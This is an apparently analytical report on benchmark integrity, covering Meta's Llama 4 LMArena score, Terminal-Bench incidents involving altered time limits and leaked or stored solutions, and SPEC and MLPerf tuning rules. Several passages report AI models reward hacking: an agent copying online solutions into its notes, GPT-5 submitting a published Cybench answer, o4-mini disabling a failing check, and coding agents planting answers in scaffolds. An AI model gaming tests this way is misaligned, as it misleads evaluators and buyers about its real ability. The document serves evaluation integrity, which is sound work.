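Arena now includes more of the setup in the names on its leaderboards. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* lists entries such as "gpt-5.6-sol-xhigh (codex-harness)", which includes the model, the reasoning effort and the scaffold. In December 2025, Arena renamed "grok-4-fast" to "grok-4-fast-chat" to match the variant it had tested. These labels are clearly better than a note in a company's announcement because readers who look only at the ranking still see them.

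### What is scored must be what is offered

The earlier disputes concerned changes to the harness H in B(M, H), with the model M held fixed. Meta instead changed the model, reporting B(M′, H) for the chat version M′ beside the name and price of the released model M. Running M in more harnesses would not make that figure a score for M, and outsiders could not check it because they did not have M′.

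Training a version for conversation is legitimate, and 1417 would have been a fair score for the chat version if Meta had released it under a separate name. The best defence of using that score for Maverick is that the weights were open, so customers could train a chat version themselves. Meta's spokesperson hinted at this by saying the company looked forward to seeing how developers customised Llama 4. But the score depended on Meta's own further training, and a customer without that training recipe could not count on matching it.

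Meta's fine print was accurate, but it did not fix the mismatch. The main text also mentioned an "experimental chat version", and these disclosures helped researchers discover the difference within days. But as heise online points out, the entry's "Experimental" label did not tell readers that the results did not apply to the free model. Even a careful reader could not have worked out the released model's score, because nobody had published it. Willison, who had missed the note at launch, told The Verge that the score was "completely worthless to me" because the model behind it was unavailable. Meta could have solved the problem by releasing the chat version or by publishing the released model's score beside the 1417.

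A related problem arises when a developer tests its model at a setting it does not sell, such as a reasoning effort ten times higher than any customers can buy. Customers use the same weights, so the score is evidence of what the model can do, and it would be useful to a government assessing the model's dangers. Microsoft's 90.10% for GPT-4 on MMLU was similar, because ordinary customers could not reproduce it. But buyers cannot get that performance until the developer sells the setting, just as they could not get the performance behind Maverick's 1417.

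A score presented to buyers should therefore come from a model and settings they can buy at the price shown with the score. A developer can still publish results from a research version or from settings it doesn't sell, as long as it gives that version a different name from the product and shows the product's score alongside.

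## Terminal-Bench: changed time limits and leaked answers

The disputes over Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, were about time limits or the agent's scaffold, whereas the problem with Llama 4 was which model Meta had tested. One entry gave its agent more time than the rules allowed, and in three others the agent could access tests or solutions while it worked.

### How the benchmark works

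*Terminal-Bench* (2026) describes the 89 tasks in version 2.0, which are based on problems from real workflows, such as compiling a program or repairing a broken system. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) lists the four main parts of a task: a written instruction, a container (an isolated computer environment with the files the task needs), a set of tests and a reference solution. The agent types commands in the container until it finishes or runs out of time, and the tests then check the result. The agent should not see the tests beforehand, because they often reveal the required output.

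Anyone may enter a scaffold and model pair on the Terminal-Bench leaderboard, and each pair attempts every task five times. The leaderboard for version 2.1 lists Claude Fable 5 at 83.1% in Claude Code and at 80.4% in Terminus 2, the plain scaffold that comes with the benchmark. Entrants can add memory, combine several models or rewrite the instructions. But they must all solve the same tasks within the same limits, and the agent must work out the answers itself.

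That last condition is hard to enforce because the tasks and their solutions are public and the agents can use the internet.

### Four incidents

The mildest incident involved only time limits. In September 2025, OpenBlock Labs submitted an agent, OB-1, that seemed to take first place on version 1.0. According to Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard Integrity and Timeouts* (2025), the company had set a 30-minute limit for every task, although most tasks allowed only five minutes. This raised the limit on 75 tasks, left it unchanged on two and lowered it on three. OpenBlock said it had not known that changing the limits broke the rules. The maintainers believed the company, replaced the score with a footnote and asked for a new run.

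The three lowered limits support OpenBlock's account, since someone looking for an advantage would have had no reason to lower them. OB-1 also returned to first place under the correct limits, so it did not need the extra time to lead. The maintainers did not publish the two scores side by side, a comparison that would have shown how many points the extra time added.

The maintainers describe the other three incidents, all cases of leakage, in a later Terminal-Bench notice. A company called QuantFlow entered an agent named Pilot, whose setup files included the test folder for each task. QuantFlow said it included the folders by accident when adapting its internal testing code for the official submission. The explanation is plausible, because a company that tests its own agent has to keep the tests somewhere. The maintainers removed the entry and invited QuantFlow to resubmit.

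ForgeCode's agent starts each task by writing an instruction file for itself. Many coding agents use such files, normally to describe a project and its conventions. But in several trials, the agent found the task's solution on the internet and copied it into the file. The maintainers changed the scores for those trials to zero. Their notice includes no explanation from ForgeCode.

The most serious case again involved OB-1, which the maintainers removed from the leaderboard after finding that OpenBlock had stored encrypted solutions inside the agent program. OpenBlock has since apologised publicly. A stored solution can replace an agent's work entirely, whereas tests only tell it what the work must achieve. Encryption also prevents a reviewer from finding the answers by reading the program, and it makes an accident less plausible than in QuantFlow's case. However, some software encrypts all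 its contents automatically, and the notice does not explain how the solutions got there.

### What the traces showed

Stein and colleagues audited agent benchmarks in 2026 by searching traces, the step-by-step records of what agents did. An agent that copies a leaked solution passes the same tests as one that works it out, so a leak can be visible in the trace but not in the score.

ForgeCode's *Benchmarks Don't Matter* carries a banner advertising first place on Terminal-Bench with 81.8%. When Stein and colleagues replaced the affected runs, the score fell to about 71.7%. The 10-point difference equals about nine of the 89 tasks and is several times the 2-to-3-point margin of error that the leaderboard gives for most entries. ForgeCode kept most of its score, so the agent was capable, but the leaked answers raised that score by more than the usual gap between neighbouring entries.

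The maintainers scored runs with copied answers as zero, which has a different effect from replacing them. Suppose an agent passes 80 of 100 trials but copied the answer in ten of those 80. Scoring the ten as zero gives 70%. Leaving them out gives 70 of 90, or 78%, which is too high if the agent copied mainly on tasks it found hard. If the tester reruns the ten without the leak and the agent passes four, the score is 74%. Replacing the runs gives the best estimate of what the agent can do, while scoring them as zero is simpler and does not reward copying.

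Stein and colleagues also found a fault in the retrieval step of a scaffold on a leaderboard for programming-contest problems. Retrieval is a legitimate method, similar to how a human contestant learns from old problems. *Can Language Models Solve Olympiad Programming?* (2024) introduced a benchmark of 307 contest problems. GPT-4 solved 8.7% of them in one attempt with ordinary step-by-step prompting, and 20.2% when it could also reflect on its mistakes and consult a collection of other solved problems.

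The method fails if the collection still contains the problem the model is trying to solve. A search for similar problems will then probably return that same problem and put its solution in the prompt, even if nobody deliberately wrote an answer into the scaffold. The description "with retrieval" would be accurate whether or not the collection contained the problem, just as "few-shot" was accurate for the τ-bench agent whose examples included test tasks.

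### When a coding agent writes the leak

Stein and colleagues suggest that coding agents wrote some of the leaks without anyone asking them to. Companies now use such agents to build their scaffolds. A programmer might ask one to improve a scaffold that fails on certain tasks. The agent reads the failed runs, sees what the tests expected, and adds "notes" that contain the answers. The score rises, and the programmer may submit the new version without reading every file.

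If this happened, it is hard to say that the company intended to cheat, or even that it knew. Outsiders usually cannot check, because a company that planted answers on purpose could also blame its coding agent, and the files in the scaffold would look the same in both cases.

Whether anyone intended to cheat is therefore a poor test of whether a score is valid. The 81.8% score would mislead a buyer just as much whether a person or a program had caused the leak. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, takes a similar view of models that exploit loopholes. It considers whether the solution violated the evaluator's intent, without trying to decide whether the model understood that it was breaking a rule. The maintainers also define cheating by a submitter without mentioning the submitter's intent.

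Answers can leak by accident, even when the evaluator has no score to promote. CAISI discovered that it had left the solution to a Cybench puzzle in a configuration file, where agents found it. Treating every such mistake as fraud would be unfair. The maintainers decide case by case whether a company may resubmit, and intent is relevant when they decide whether to trust it again. But the company is still responsible for what it submits, because it chose the coding agent and could have inspected the result.

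Developers can also prevent some of these leaks by holding out some tasks for the final test. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) had AI agents try to improve a Terminal-Bench scaffold using only 36 of the tasks, and tested the result on the other 53, which had a similar mix of easy and hard tasks. Copying answers to the 36 tasks into the scaffold would not help on the other 53, but this protection fails if the agent building the scaffold can find the held-out tasks online.

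### Cheating by a submitter and reward hacking by a model

The Terminal-Bench team and CAISI define "cheating" differently. The Terminal-Bench team uses the word for a submitter who changes the benchmark to the agent's advantage or "provides task-specific information to their agent". When the model exploits a loophole, for instance by looking up a solution, the team calls it reward hacking. Hamin and Edelman, writing for CAISI, define evaluation cheating as something an AI model does, so their term corresponds to Terminal-Bench's "reward hacking" and does not cover a company that hides answers in its scaffold.

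Hamin and Edelman divide the model's conduct into solution contamination, where the model finds information that reveals the answer, and grader gaming, where it satisfies the automatic grader without doing the intended job. CAISI found both in its old transcripts by searching them with a language model and having people confirm the successful cases. GPT-5, for example, found a published solution to a Cybench puzzle and submitted the answer. OpenAI's o4-mini was supposed to fix the cause of a failing check in a program but disabled the check instead.

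Terminal-Bench scores a trial as zero for reward hacking but removes the whole submission for cheating. The difference is reasonable because cheating can affect more trials. If a model looks up the answer in one trial, the record shows where it happened, and the other trials are still good evidence. If a submitter changes the harness to extend time limits or store answers, the change may affect every trial. Removing a few results can't correct the score, because the record may not clearly show which trials benefited.

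Removing an entry for a single case of reward hacking would also punish most entrants for something they had neither planned nor encouraged. CAISI found that models had succeeded by looking up answers in at least 0.3% of its Cybench logs. If a model did the same in 0.3% of Terminal-Bench trials, independently each time, an entry with five attempts at each of 89 tasks would have about a 74% chance (1 − 0.997⁴⁴⁵) of containing at least one such trial.

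Losing single trials is too weak a penalty for a submitter who cheats deliberately, however. Suppose an agent solves a task honestly 20% of the time, and the submitter supplies the answer. If reviewers catch 30% of such trials and score them zero, the agent still gets credit 70% of the time, so the submitter gains by cheating. If one discovery voids the whole entry, a submitter who supplies answers in ten trials, each with the same 30% chance of detection, will lose the entry with probability 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%.

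ForgeCode's case falls between the two definitions. The maintainers list it as cheating but penalised it trial by trial, as they would reward hacking. The company designed the step that writes the instruction file, but the agent apparently put solutions in some of the files on its own during the test. If that is all that happened, scoring those trials as zero is the right penalty. If ForgeCode had supplied files that already contained the answers, the whole entry would have been invalid under the maintainers' rule, regardless of who or what wrote the files.

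The maintainers now require a full record of every passing trial. An AI judge checks these records for reward hacking, and submitters can dispute its findings. Automatic checks look for altered settings, but the maintainers still rely partly on other users to find cheating after publication. A judge that reads only the agent's commands could miss answers stored inside the program, since the agent might just type the correct solution. The maintainers avoid some of these problems on the version 2.1 leaderboard by running evaluations themselves.

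Better task environments also help, but they cannot block every shortcut. Poolside, a company that builds coding models, found that agents were reading solutions in the project histories left in some benchmarks' containers. Poolside removed the histories, but its *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* reports that agents then found other shortcuts, including some that no repair to the benchmark could prevent.

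### Repairing 28 tasks for everyone

Some changes to limits and tests are legitimate. In May 2026, the maintainers released version 2.1, which repaired 28 of the 89 tasks. Terminal-Bench (2026) describes three kinds of fault. Nine tasks depended on outside software or services that had changed since the benchmark came out. Eight did not provide enough resources for at least one valid solution to finish reliably. In others, the instructions did not match the tests. One task's instructions specified a query in one database language, but its tests required another.

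Outside users reported many of the faults. Work by the Chinese developer Z.AI contributed to 11 of the repairs, and the maintainers also thank Anthropic, among others. Developers have an interest in repairs that help their own models, but the maintainers decided on the changes, listed them task by task, gave the benchmark a new version number and tested many agents on both versions.

*Benchmarks as Software*, by Buchanan, Linderman and Re, reports that scores rose by up to 12 points across 19 agents while the ranking barely changed, with a rank correlation of 0.958 between the versions. In failed trials on the repaired tasks, 28.8% of the tokens went to attempts at tasks that version 2.1 confirms were solvable. The old version had counted those attempts as agent failures.

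A stable overall ranking can still hide changes that matter to a particular buyer. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* gives scores for seven models, each in Terminus 2 and in the model developer's own scaffold:

| Model | Own scaffold, 2.0 | Own scaffold, 2.1 | Terminus 2, 2.0 | Terminus 2, 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 73.3 | 79.1 | 64.7 | 68.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 76.0 | 77.3 | 55.1 | 54.8 |
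| GPT-5.4 mini | 57.8 | 66.1 | 37.8 | 36.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.0 | 70.1 | 62.9 | 63.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 51.9 | 58.5 | 48.0 | 51.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61.3 | 67.1 | 63.0 | 70.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 47.4 | 56.9 | 51.7 | 54.2 |

Claude Opus 4.6 scored 4.9 points higher in Terminus 2 than in Claude Code on version 2.0, but 6.3 points lower on version 2.1. The repairs raised scores by an average of 7.1 points in the developers' own scaffolds but only 2.5 in Terminus 2.

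The repairs are still fair, because a valid solution should pass even if some scaffolds produce more of the solutions that the old version wrongly rejected. But a developer cannot fairly compare its new 2.1 score with a rival's old 2.0 score. In such a comparison, Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code would appear to gain 12.1 points without any change in the model.

### What a time limit measures

The table also shows that scores depend heavily on the scaffold. GPT-5.4 mini scored 66.1% on version 2.1 in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, and 36.9% in Terminus 2. Buchanan and colleagues report gaps of up to 29.9 points between these two scaffolds with the same OpenAI model. When they raised the budget for each task, the gap closed. They conclude that the agents in Terminus 2 had lacked time rather than ability.

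An agent that needs eight minutes for a task with a five-minute limit gets the same score as one that could never solve it. The 36.9% is therefore a fair measure of what share of tasks GPT-5.4 mini solves in Terminus 2 within the time limits, but a poor estimate of what share it could solve with more time. The 50-step limit in one of the SWE-bench Verified experiments may have had the same effect.

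This makes OpenBlock's 30-minute limit a serious error. If extra time can close a gap of almost 30 points, an entrant could gain more by changing the limits than by switching to a better model. An agent that already finishes early would gain little, and OB-1 may have been such an agent, but a reader cannot tell from the score alone.

Speed still affects scores when every agent has the same time limit. Such a limit is a sensible test if the customer also has a deadline. For a job that can run overnight, a better measure would be how the score changes as the time limit increases. A scaffold that scores 40% after five minutes and 65% after thirty may be a poor choice for someone waiting at a keyboard but a good one for an overnight job.

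Memory and processing power raise the same problem. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* tested one Claude model in one scaffold on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with six resource settings. At the strictest setting, the system stopped a container as soon as it exceeded the recommended resources, even briefly, and 5.8% of trials failed because of infrastructure errors. With three times the recommended resources, the error rate fell to 2.1%, but the score changed no more than chance would explain, because most of the trials that had crashed would have failed anyway.

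Beyond that point, the extra resources began to make the test easier. Removing the limits reduced errors by another 1.6 points but raised the score by almost 4, because agents could install large software packages or run memory-intensive programs that the limits had ruled out. Scores differed by 6 points between the strictest and loosest settings. Anthropic recommends a limit high enough to prevent accidental crashes but not high enough to raise the score noticeably, and suggests treating leads of less than 3 points with suspicion unless the setups match.

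A developer can use different limits openly in its own report. Poolside's *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) discloses that every Terminal-Bench 2.0 task had 32 processors and 48 gigabytes of memory, compared with 2 processors and 8 gigabytes for Poolside's other coding tests. Poolside also repaired some containers and graders, averaged the scores from four runs, and found no significant reward hacking when it checked them. Its smaller model scored 35.7%. The report's table lists this score beside rivals' scores from other setups, so a small gap between them would mean little. But readers can see what Poolside changed, and it did not enter the result on a leaderboard that promises equal limits. OpenBlock's first score, by contrast, appeared to come from the same test as everyone else's, although its agent had six times as long for most of the tasks.

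## SPEC and MLPerf: how computer benchmarks limit tuning

Chip makers have argued about fair tuning for more than three decades, and their rules are far more detailed than those of any AI leaderboard. The Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), a consortium of competing companies, publishes SPEC CPU, which measures how fast a processor runs ordinary programs, such as a chess engine or a database. MLPerf, a newer set of tests, measures how fast computer systems train and run AI models.

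SPEC supplies its test programs as source code, which a compiler must translate into instructions for the chip. Different compilers, or the same compiler with different settings (called flags), can produce faster or slower instructions from the same source code. A SPEC score therefore measures the chip and the compiler together, much as an AI benchmark score measures the model and the harness together.

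### Base and peak

For each program, the tester divides the time on a reference machine by the time on the tested system. The overall score is the geometric mean of these ratios, which is the *n*th root of their product for *n* programs. SPEC's current run rules require testers to run every program three times and use the median time, or twice and use the slower time, so they cannot submit the best of several runs.

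The rules define a base score and a peak score. For a base score, the tester must use the same compiler flags for all programs in a suite that are written in the same language, except where a program needs an approved exception to work at all. For a peak score, the tester may choose different flags for each program.

Suppose a suite has two programs. Flag A makes them run 10 and 8.1 times as fast as on the reference machine, and flag B makes both run 9 times as fast. The base score is 9 with either flag, since √(10 × 8.1) = √(9 × 9) = 9. The peak score uses A for the first program and B for the second, which gives √(10 × 9), or about 9.5, on the same chip. The base score estimates the speed a customer gets without tuning each program, and the peak score estimates the speed with that tuning.

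Peak scores are optional, but anyone who publishes one on SPEC's website must publish the base score too. A company that publishes a peak score elsewhere must supply the base score on request.

Peak also permits a technique that resembles tuning a prompt on a validation set. The compiler recompiles a program using data recorded while the program ran. SPEC gives each program separate "train" and "ref" inputs. The recorded data may come only from runs on the train inputs, while the score comes from the ref inputs. This holds out the scoring inputs but not the program, so it is a weaker test than running a scaffold on new tasks.

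### The rule Intel's compiler broke

Separate labels would not help if a compiler could recognise a test program and treat it specially. The rules for the previous suites, SPEC CPU 2017, therefore set conditions on optimisations. SPEC (2020) required an optimisation to produce correct code and improve performance "for a class of programs larger than" the suites. The vendor also had to recommend it for such a class, document it and make it generally available. SPEC admitted that it is sometimes hard to distinguish a legitimate optimisation that happens to help a benchmark from one that targets it.

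In February 2024, SPEC applied this generality rule to Intel's compiler over its handling of one test program, xalancbmk, which converts XML documents into web pages and other formats. In its ruling, reproduced in ServeTheHome's *Over 2000 SPEC CPU 2017 Results Flagged for Compiler Optimization* (2024), SPEC found that the compiler used "a priori knowledge of the SPEC code and dataset" to transform the program in a way that had "narrow applicability". SPEC said it would publish no more results that use the optimisation.

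The ruling doesn't describe the transformation, so outsiders cannot judge how narrow it was. People use Xalan outside the benchmark, and an optimisation that sped up all its conversions would have helped them. But SPEC's reference to the dataset suggests that some of the gain depended on the documents in the test. The rule required optimisations to benefit other programs as well, so producing the right output was not a sufficient defence.

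ServeTheHome first counted more than 2,000 affected results, then more than 2,500. Tom's Hardware's *SPEC invalidates 2600 Intel CPU benchmarks* puts the total at more than 2,600, mostly for Intel's Sapphire Rapids server chips. The marked results include servers from Dell and HPE, so many of the people who relied on the compiler did not work for Intel.

A comparison of two servers in ServeTheHome's *Impact of Intel Compiler Optimizations on SPEC CPU2017 Example* shows the optimisation's effect. An HPE server with two 60-core Sapphire Rapids chips used the old compiler, which included the optimisation. A Dell server used a compiler without it, and had two newer 60-core chips with nearly the same core design and higher clock speeds. The Dell server was faster on nine of the ten programs but clearly slower on xalancbmk. The servers differed in other ways, but those differences should have affected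 the other nine programs too.

Speeding up one program in ten can still raise the overall score noticeably. TechRadar's *SPEC invalidates thousands of benchmark results* cites an estimate from the hardware site Phoronix that the optimisation raised overall scores by about 9% on the test of single-task speed and 4% on the test of total throughput. Because the overall score is a geometric mean of ten ratios, a 9% rise from one program means that program ran about 1.09¹⁰, or 2.4, times as fast, and a 4% rise means it ran about 1.5 times as fast.

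Intel had already removed the optimisation when SPEC added the notes to the results. Version 2023.2.3 of its compiler, which server makers generally used for the next generation of chips, did not contain it. ServeTheHome suspects that the parties had discussed the problem well before the notes appeared.

SPEC attached a note to the results and left them up "for historical reference", so the word "invalidates" in both headlines overstates what it did. When SPEC finds that a published result broke the rules, it normally replaces the figures with "NC", for non-compliant. Because the figures stayed up this time, ServeTheHome could still compare the HPE server's results line by line. This was lenient to companies that had used a standard Intel product in good faith, but a buyer who looked only at the score would still have seen the inflated number.

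### A numerical test for narrow tuning

The current suites, SPEC CPU 2026, came out on 5 May 2026. SPEC (2026) expanded the suites from 43 benchmarks to 52 and replaced part of the old generality rule with a more precise ban on "benchmark specials". These are optimisations tuned so narrowly to a SPEC program that they would not reasonably apply to independently written software.

An optimisation counts as a special if it recognises a benchmark by its name or file path, if the compiler contains pieces of the benchmark, or if it depends on information that could only have come from a SPEC program. A vendor can show that an optimisation is not a special by finding a piece of independently written, real-world software that it speeds up by more than 1.75%. The vendor runs the software ten times with the optimisation and ten times without it, then compares the medians. SPEC must be able to review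 the software's source code, and nobody may alter the software to resemble a SPEC program.

If a vendor's optimisation meets both descriptions or neither, SPEC's committee must judge the case. It considers, for example, whether the conditions that trigger the optimisation are too specific to arise in real software. It counts in the vendor's favour if a compiler maintained by a broad community has accepted the optimisation.

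These tests might not have settled the Intel case by themselves. SPEC's finding about prior knowledge would probably have made the optimisation a special, but if Intel had found one unrelated XML program that ran 2% faster, the case would have gone to the committee. One program is also weaker evidence of general usefulness than the "class of programs" in the old rule. But a vendor can run the new test before releasing a compiler, without having to guess what the committee will think.

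The rules still allow much tuning on the benchmark. A tester may try many combinations of compiler flags on the test programs and keep the fastest, which is called flag mining. ServeTheHome's *The Case for Compilers* notes that compiler developers may also optimise for the suite within the rules, and that scores rise most just after a suite comes out. Part of that rise comes from better compilers rather than better chips, just as a model's score can rise when its harness improves.

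### Competitors as reviewers

SPEC has no independent auditor. It assumes that testers are honest and relies on disclosure and review by other members to catch mistakes. Published results must include enough detail for someone else to reproduce them, including the configuration file, every setting changed from its default and an explanation of each flag. Each explanation should let a technical reader form a first opinion about whether to use the flag themselves.

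The committee usually spends two weeks reviewing each result submitted to SPEC's website. According to SPEC's policy document, each result is assigned at least one primary reviewer, who should not work for a vendor of technology that affected the score. Other members can also read the result, and they have a commercial reason to look for errors in a rival's. If the committee votes to reject a result, the submitter can appeal to a steering committee and then to SPEC's board.

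Review puts a company with a new technique at a disadvantage, because its rivals see how the technique works. SPEC asks members not to use a new optimisation from another member's submission until the review ends. They may still try to beat that submission's score by other means.

A company can publish a SPEC result without review, but it must still follow SPEC's rules. Unless the company marks the result as an estimate, any SPEC member may request the full record, which the company must supply within ten working days. For estimates, the company must put "est." or "estimated" beside each number "rather than burying a footnote at the bottom of a page". Under such a rule, Meta could not have relied on fine print for Maverick's score of 1417.

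The Intel case shows the limits of this system. SPEC published more than 2,600 results on its website before the ruling, although competitors had the chance to review them. A reviewer can check the flags in a configuration file far more easily than the inner workings of a commercial compiler.

### What MLPerf holds fixed

MLPerf compares the hardware and software that run AI models, rather than the models' abilities. In an image recognition test, for instance, every system might run the same model and be scored on how many images it processes per second. The industry group MLCommons runs the tests and supplies a reference implementation of each one.

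MLPerf submitters may rewrite the reference implementation for their own hardware. Embedded Computing Design's *MLPerf* explains that a company can optimise the supplied model and choose its own software tools and hardware, within limits. These limits depend on the division it enters. MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results* describes the Closed division as an "apples-to-apples" comparison, in which everyone must use the same model as the reference. The Open division allows a different model or retraining.

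A 2024 version of MLCommons' *Submission Guidelines* set no minimum accuracy for entries in the Open division, so a faster result there could come from a smaller model that made more mistakes. Submitters still had to measure accuracy on the test's dataset unless they had approval to do otherwise. Open entries didn't need the two or three extra runs used to check that Closed entries followed the rules.

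One version of MLCommons' *Inference Rules*, which cover running a trained model, also forbids systems from detecting the benchmark and behaving differently. A separate rule bars an implementation from encoding "any information about the content of the input dataset in any form". Storing the answer to each test image would break this rule. Read literally, it would even forbid reserving just enough memory for the longest test input, which makes it stricter than SPEC's rules on choosing flags. Under the same version, the seed for the test's random numbers is announced only a week before the deadline, so submitters have little time to tune for a particular sequence.

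Enforcement again depends partly on competitors, since companies that enter a round also help to review it. MLCommons requires source code that others can inspect and use to replicate a result, and a review committee oversees publication. Some entries are also audited. *MLPerf-Inference Audit Guidelines* (Jiang, 2022) lists the standard steps but lets the auditor examine anything else that looks suspicious.

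MLCommons also regulates how companies advertise their scores. The May 2024 version of its *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines* requires comparisons to clearly identify any difference in version, division, number of chips or verification status. A company that compares an Open result with a Closed one must also explain why the Open result would not qualify as Closed. Companies may not compare MLPerf results with scores from outside MLPerf, so a table that mixed official results with a company's own measurements would break the rules.

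### Which rules would work for AI models

Reporting two labelled results would work for AI models with little change, with a base score from a standard harness and a peak score from the developer's own. The SWE-bench maintainers and ARC Prize already separate the two. Terminal-Bench and Scale's SWE-bench Pro table disclose scaffold differences but rank all scores together.

Developers' launch announcements have no such divisions, and SPEC's rule that a peak score must appear with a base score would improve them most. Under that rule, OpenAI's table for GPT-6 Astra would have had to show the 62.7% from the standard harness as well as the 99.9%.

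SPEC CPU 2026 results now show whether the tester used a vendor's compiler or one supported by an open-source community (Madhav, Lee and colleagues, 2026, *SPEC CPU*). Madhav, Lee and colleagues, who work for competing companies including Intel, AMD and Nvidia, argue that this distinction better reflects the performance people get with different software. AI leaderboards could draw a similar distinction by separating scores in a developer's own coding product from scores in an open scaffold that anyone can inspect.

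The generality rule can apply to scaffolds because a tester can usually remove one feature and measure the difference. For example, a developer who adds an instruction to a prompt can run the model with and without it on independent tasks. The 1.75% threshold would be hard to copy, however. Ten runs are enough for SPEC because its programs do the same work every time, whereas an AI agent may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. In Liu and Han's experiments with coding scaffolds, it took about 445 tasks to detect a 5-point difference 80% of the time. The number of tasks needed grows with the inverse square of the difference, so detecting 1.75 points equally reliably would take 445 × (5/1.75)², or about 3,600 tasks.

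Random variation is another reason AI benchmarks should not copy SPEC's tolerance of searching for the fastest combination of compiler flags. When run times barely vary, the fastest of a hundred combinations really is faster on those programs. The best of a hundred prompts may lead largely by luck, so an AI benchmark's rules should require a score on held-out tasks.

Another SPEC rule is useful for agents with memory. SPEC allows processors and system software to adapt to a program while it runs, but nothing about a specific program may carry over to its next run, even by accident. SPEC's extreme example is a system that recognises the program and its inputs and simply prints the answer. An agent with memory that makes five attempts at each Terminal-Bench task raises the same problem. Under a similar rule, it could keep general skills between attempts but not notes about the task.

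These rules are much harder to enforce when the adaptation is in the model. SPEC can read the code of a compiler optimisation and switch it off. But if a developer trains a model on thousands of invented bug reports that closely resemble those in SWE-bench, the training changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, and no identifiable part of them contains the adaptation. The developer could train a second model without those reports and compare the two, but this might be very expensive, and outsiders could not do it.

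MLPerf's Closed division avoids this difficulty by giving everyone the same model. A leaderboard for AI models cannot do that, because its purpose is to compare models with different weights. It can require the same harness for every model, but it has to judge the training by its results. In the Intel case, the results on the nine other programs provided this evidence, since a faster chip should not have been slower on only one program. New tasks of the same kind can provide similar evidence about a model, but it is weaker because a model's abilities can also be uneven for innocent reasons. Disclosing training data would help, but reviewers would still have to decide whether a set of examples taught a general skill or mainly prepared the model for the test.

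### The case against strict rules

Strict rules take a lot of work. SPEC recommends that each voting member of a benchmark committee contribute at least 48 person-hours a month. According to SPEC's product page, the 2026 suites cost new customers $3,000 and non-profit organisations $750, while accredited academic institutions can get them free. Non-members also pay to publish results on SPEC's website. These sums are trivial for Intel or OpenAI, but the staff time could discourage a small laboratory from taking part. If only large companies can spare the staff to help write the rules, the rules may come to suit them.

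The process is also slow. Madhav and colleagues report that the search for new test programs ran from February 2020 to March 2023, and the suites appeared three years later, nine years after the previous version. AI tests can become obsolete much faster. On ARC-AGI-3, the best scores rose from below 1% to 100% in eight months, so a committee that took a year to decide whether to allow providers' memory features would have been too late.

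Rules can also make a test less like real use. SPEC makes its programs portable by replacing code written by hand for particular chips, although the original applications may depend on that code for speed. Madhav and colleagues say this is often the largest departure from the original software. SPEC also leaves out programs in languages such as Java, because compiling code while it runs makes the results vary too much. A chip maker that improves performance for Java users therefore gets no credit in its SPEC score. Similarly, if an AI leaderboard cut off internet access to make runs repeatable, a model would get no credit for being good at finding documentation online.

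A company may then work on scoring well under the rules rather than serving its customers. MLPerf's Closed division, for example, gives no credit for replacing the reference model with a better design, even if customers would prefer it. The Open division exists partly to avoid this problem, but more divisions make the results harder to read. HPCwire's *Nvidia, Qualcomm Shine in MLPerf Inference* (2022) observed that the growing variety of submitters and systems had made the scores harder to interpret, though the divisions allowed finer comparisons for readers willing to make the effort.

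These objections are strongest against rules that dictate how people may build or study a system, which SPEC mostly avoids. Madhav and colleagues compare the suites to a tape measure and note that only a small share of users submit official scores. Researchers may use experimental compilers and unfinished chips as long as they disclose how they departed from the rules and mark their scores as estimates. AI developers could similarly be free to try any scaffold, and would need to follow the strict procedure only when presenting a score as directly comparable with a rival's.

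## Which tests separate adaptation from manipulation

SPEC's committee can compare a disputed optimisation with a written rule. Most AI scores appear in papers and launch announcements that no committee reviews, so readers have to judge a changed harness for themselves. Seven tests cover most of what people disputed in the eight cases:

1. No answers: the harness gives the model no information about single tasks.
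2. New tasks: the change also helps on held-out tasks.
3. Equal effort: every model in the comparison got the same tuning, attempts and repairs.
4. Limits: the run kept the benchmark's limits on time, attempts, resources and tools.
5. Available: users can obtain the tested system.
6. Blind choice: the tester settled the setup without looking at the reported score.
7. Claim: the claim attached to the score names what the tester measured.

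Terminal-Bench has two rows in the table because its incidents failed for different reasons. "Partly" in the last column means the developer described the setup somewhere but left it out of the headline or the comparison. Several entries are judgements based on incomplete records.

| Change | No answers | New tasks | Equal effort | Limits | Available | Blind choice | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
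| Parser repair after Llama 4's low scores | Yes | Probably | Unknown | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Gemini Ultra's vote with a threshold, MMLU | Yes | Probably | Partly | Yes | Unknown | Partly | Partly |
| Advice added to τ-bench policies | Probably | Unknown | Unknown | Partly | Yes | Unknown | Partly |
| Developers' own scaffolds, SWE-bench | Usually | Unknown | Rarely | Varies | Often | Unknown | Varies |
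| GPT-6 Astra's memory options, ARC-AGI-3 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Partly |
| Llama 4 chat version, LMArena | Yes | Unknown | No | Yes | No | Probably not | No |
| Longer time limits, Terminal-Bench | Yes | Probably | No | No | Unknown | Probably | No |
| Stored solutions, Terminal-Bench | No | No | No | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | No |
| Intel's compiler, SPEC CPU | No | Probably not | Unknown | Yes | Yes | Probably not | Partly |

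(Astra gets a "yes" for limits because ARC Prize ran the tests itself and exceeded its own spending limit in both harnesses.)

Counting how many tests a change passes is a poor way to judge it, because some failures invalidate a score and others matter only for certain claims. The parser repair fails one test even though it was correct, and Intel's compiler passes two even though SPEC rejected its optimisation.

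### Leaked answers and altered limits

A benchmark score is useful as evidence about tasks outside the benchmark. A model that solves 80% of Terminal-Bench's problems can probably solve many other command-line problems. If the agent program contains the solutions, readers can no longer draw that conclusion. Disclosing this with a label such as "solutions included" would be honest, but readers would still have to ignore the score.

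Changing a time or step limit does less damage, because an agent that repairs a system in thirty minutes has still repaired it, even if the rules allowed only five. But the result belongs to a different test, and disclosing the change doesn't make it comparable with entries that kept to five minutes. Anthropic's higher step limit on τ-bench is rated "partly" because almost no run used the extra steps.

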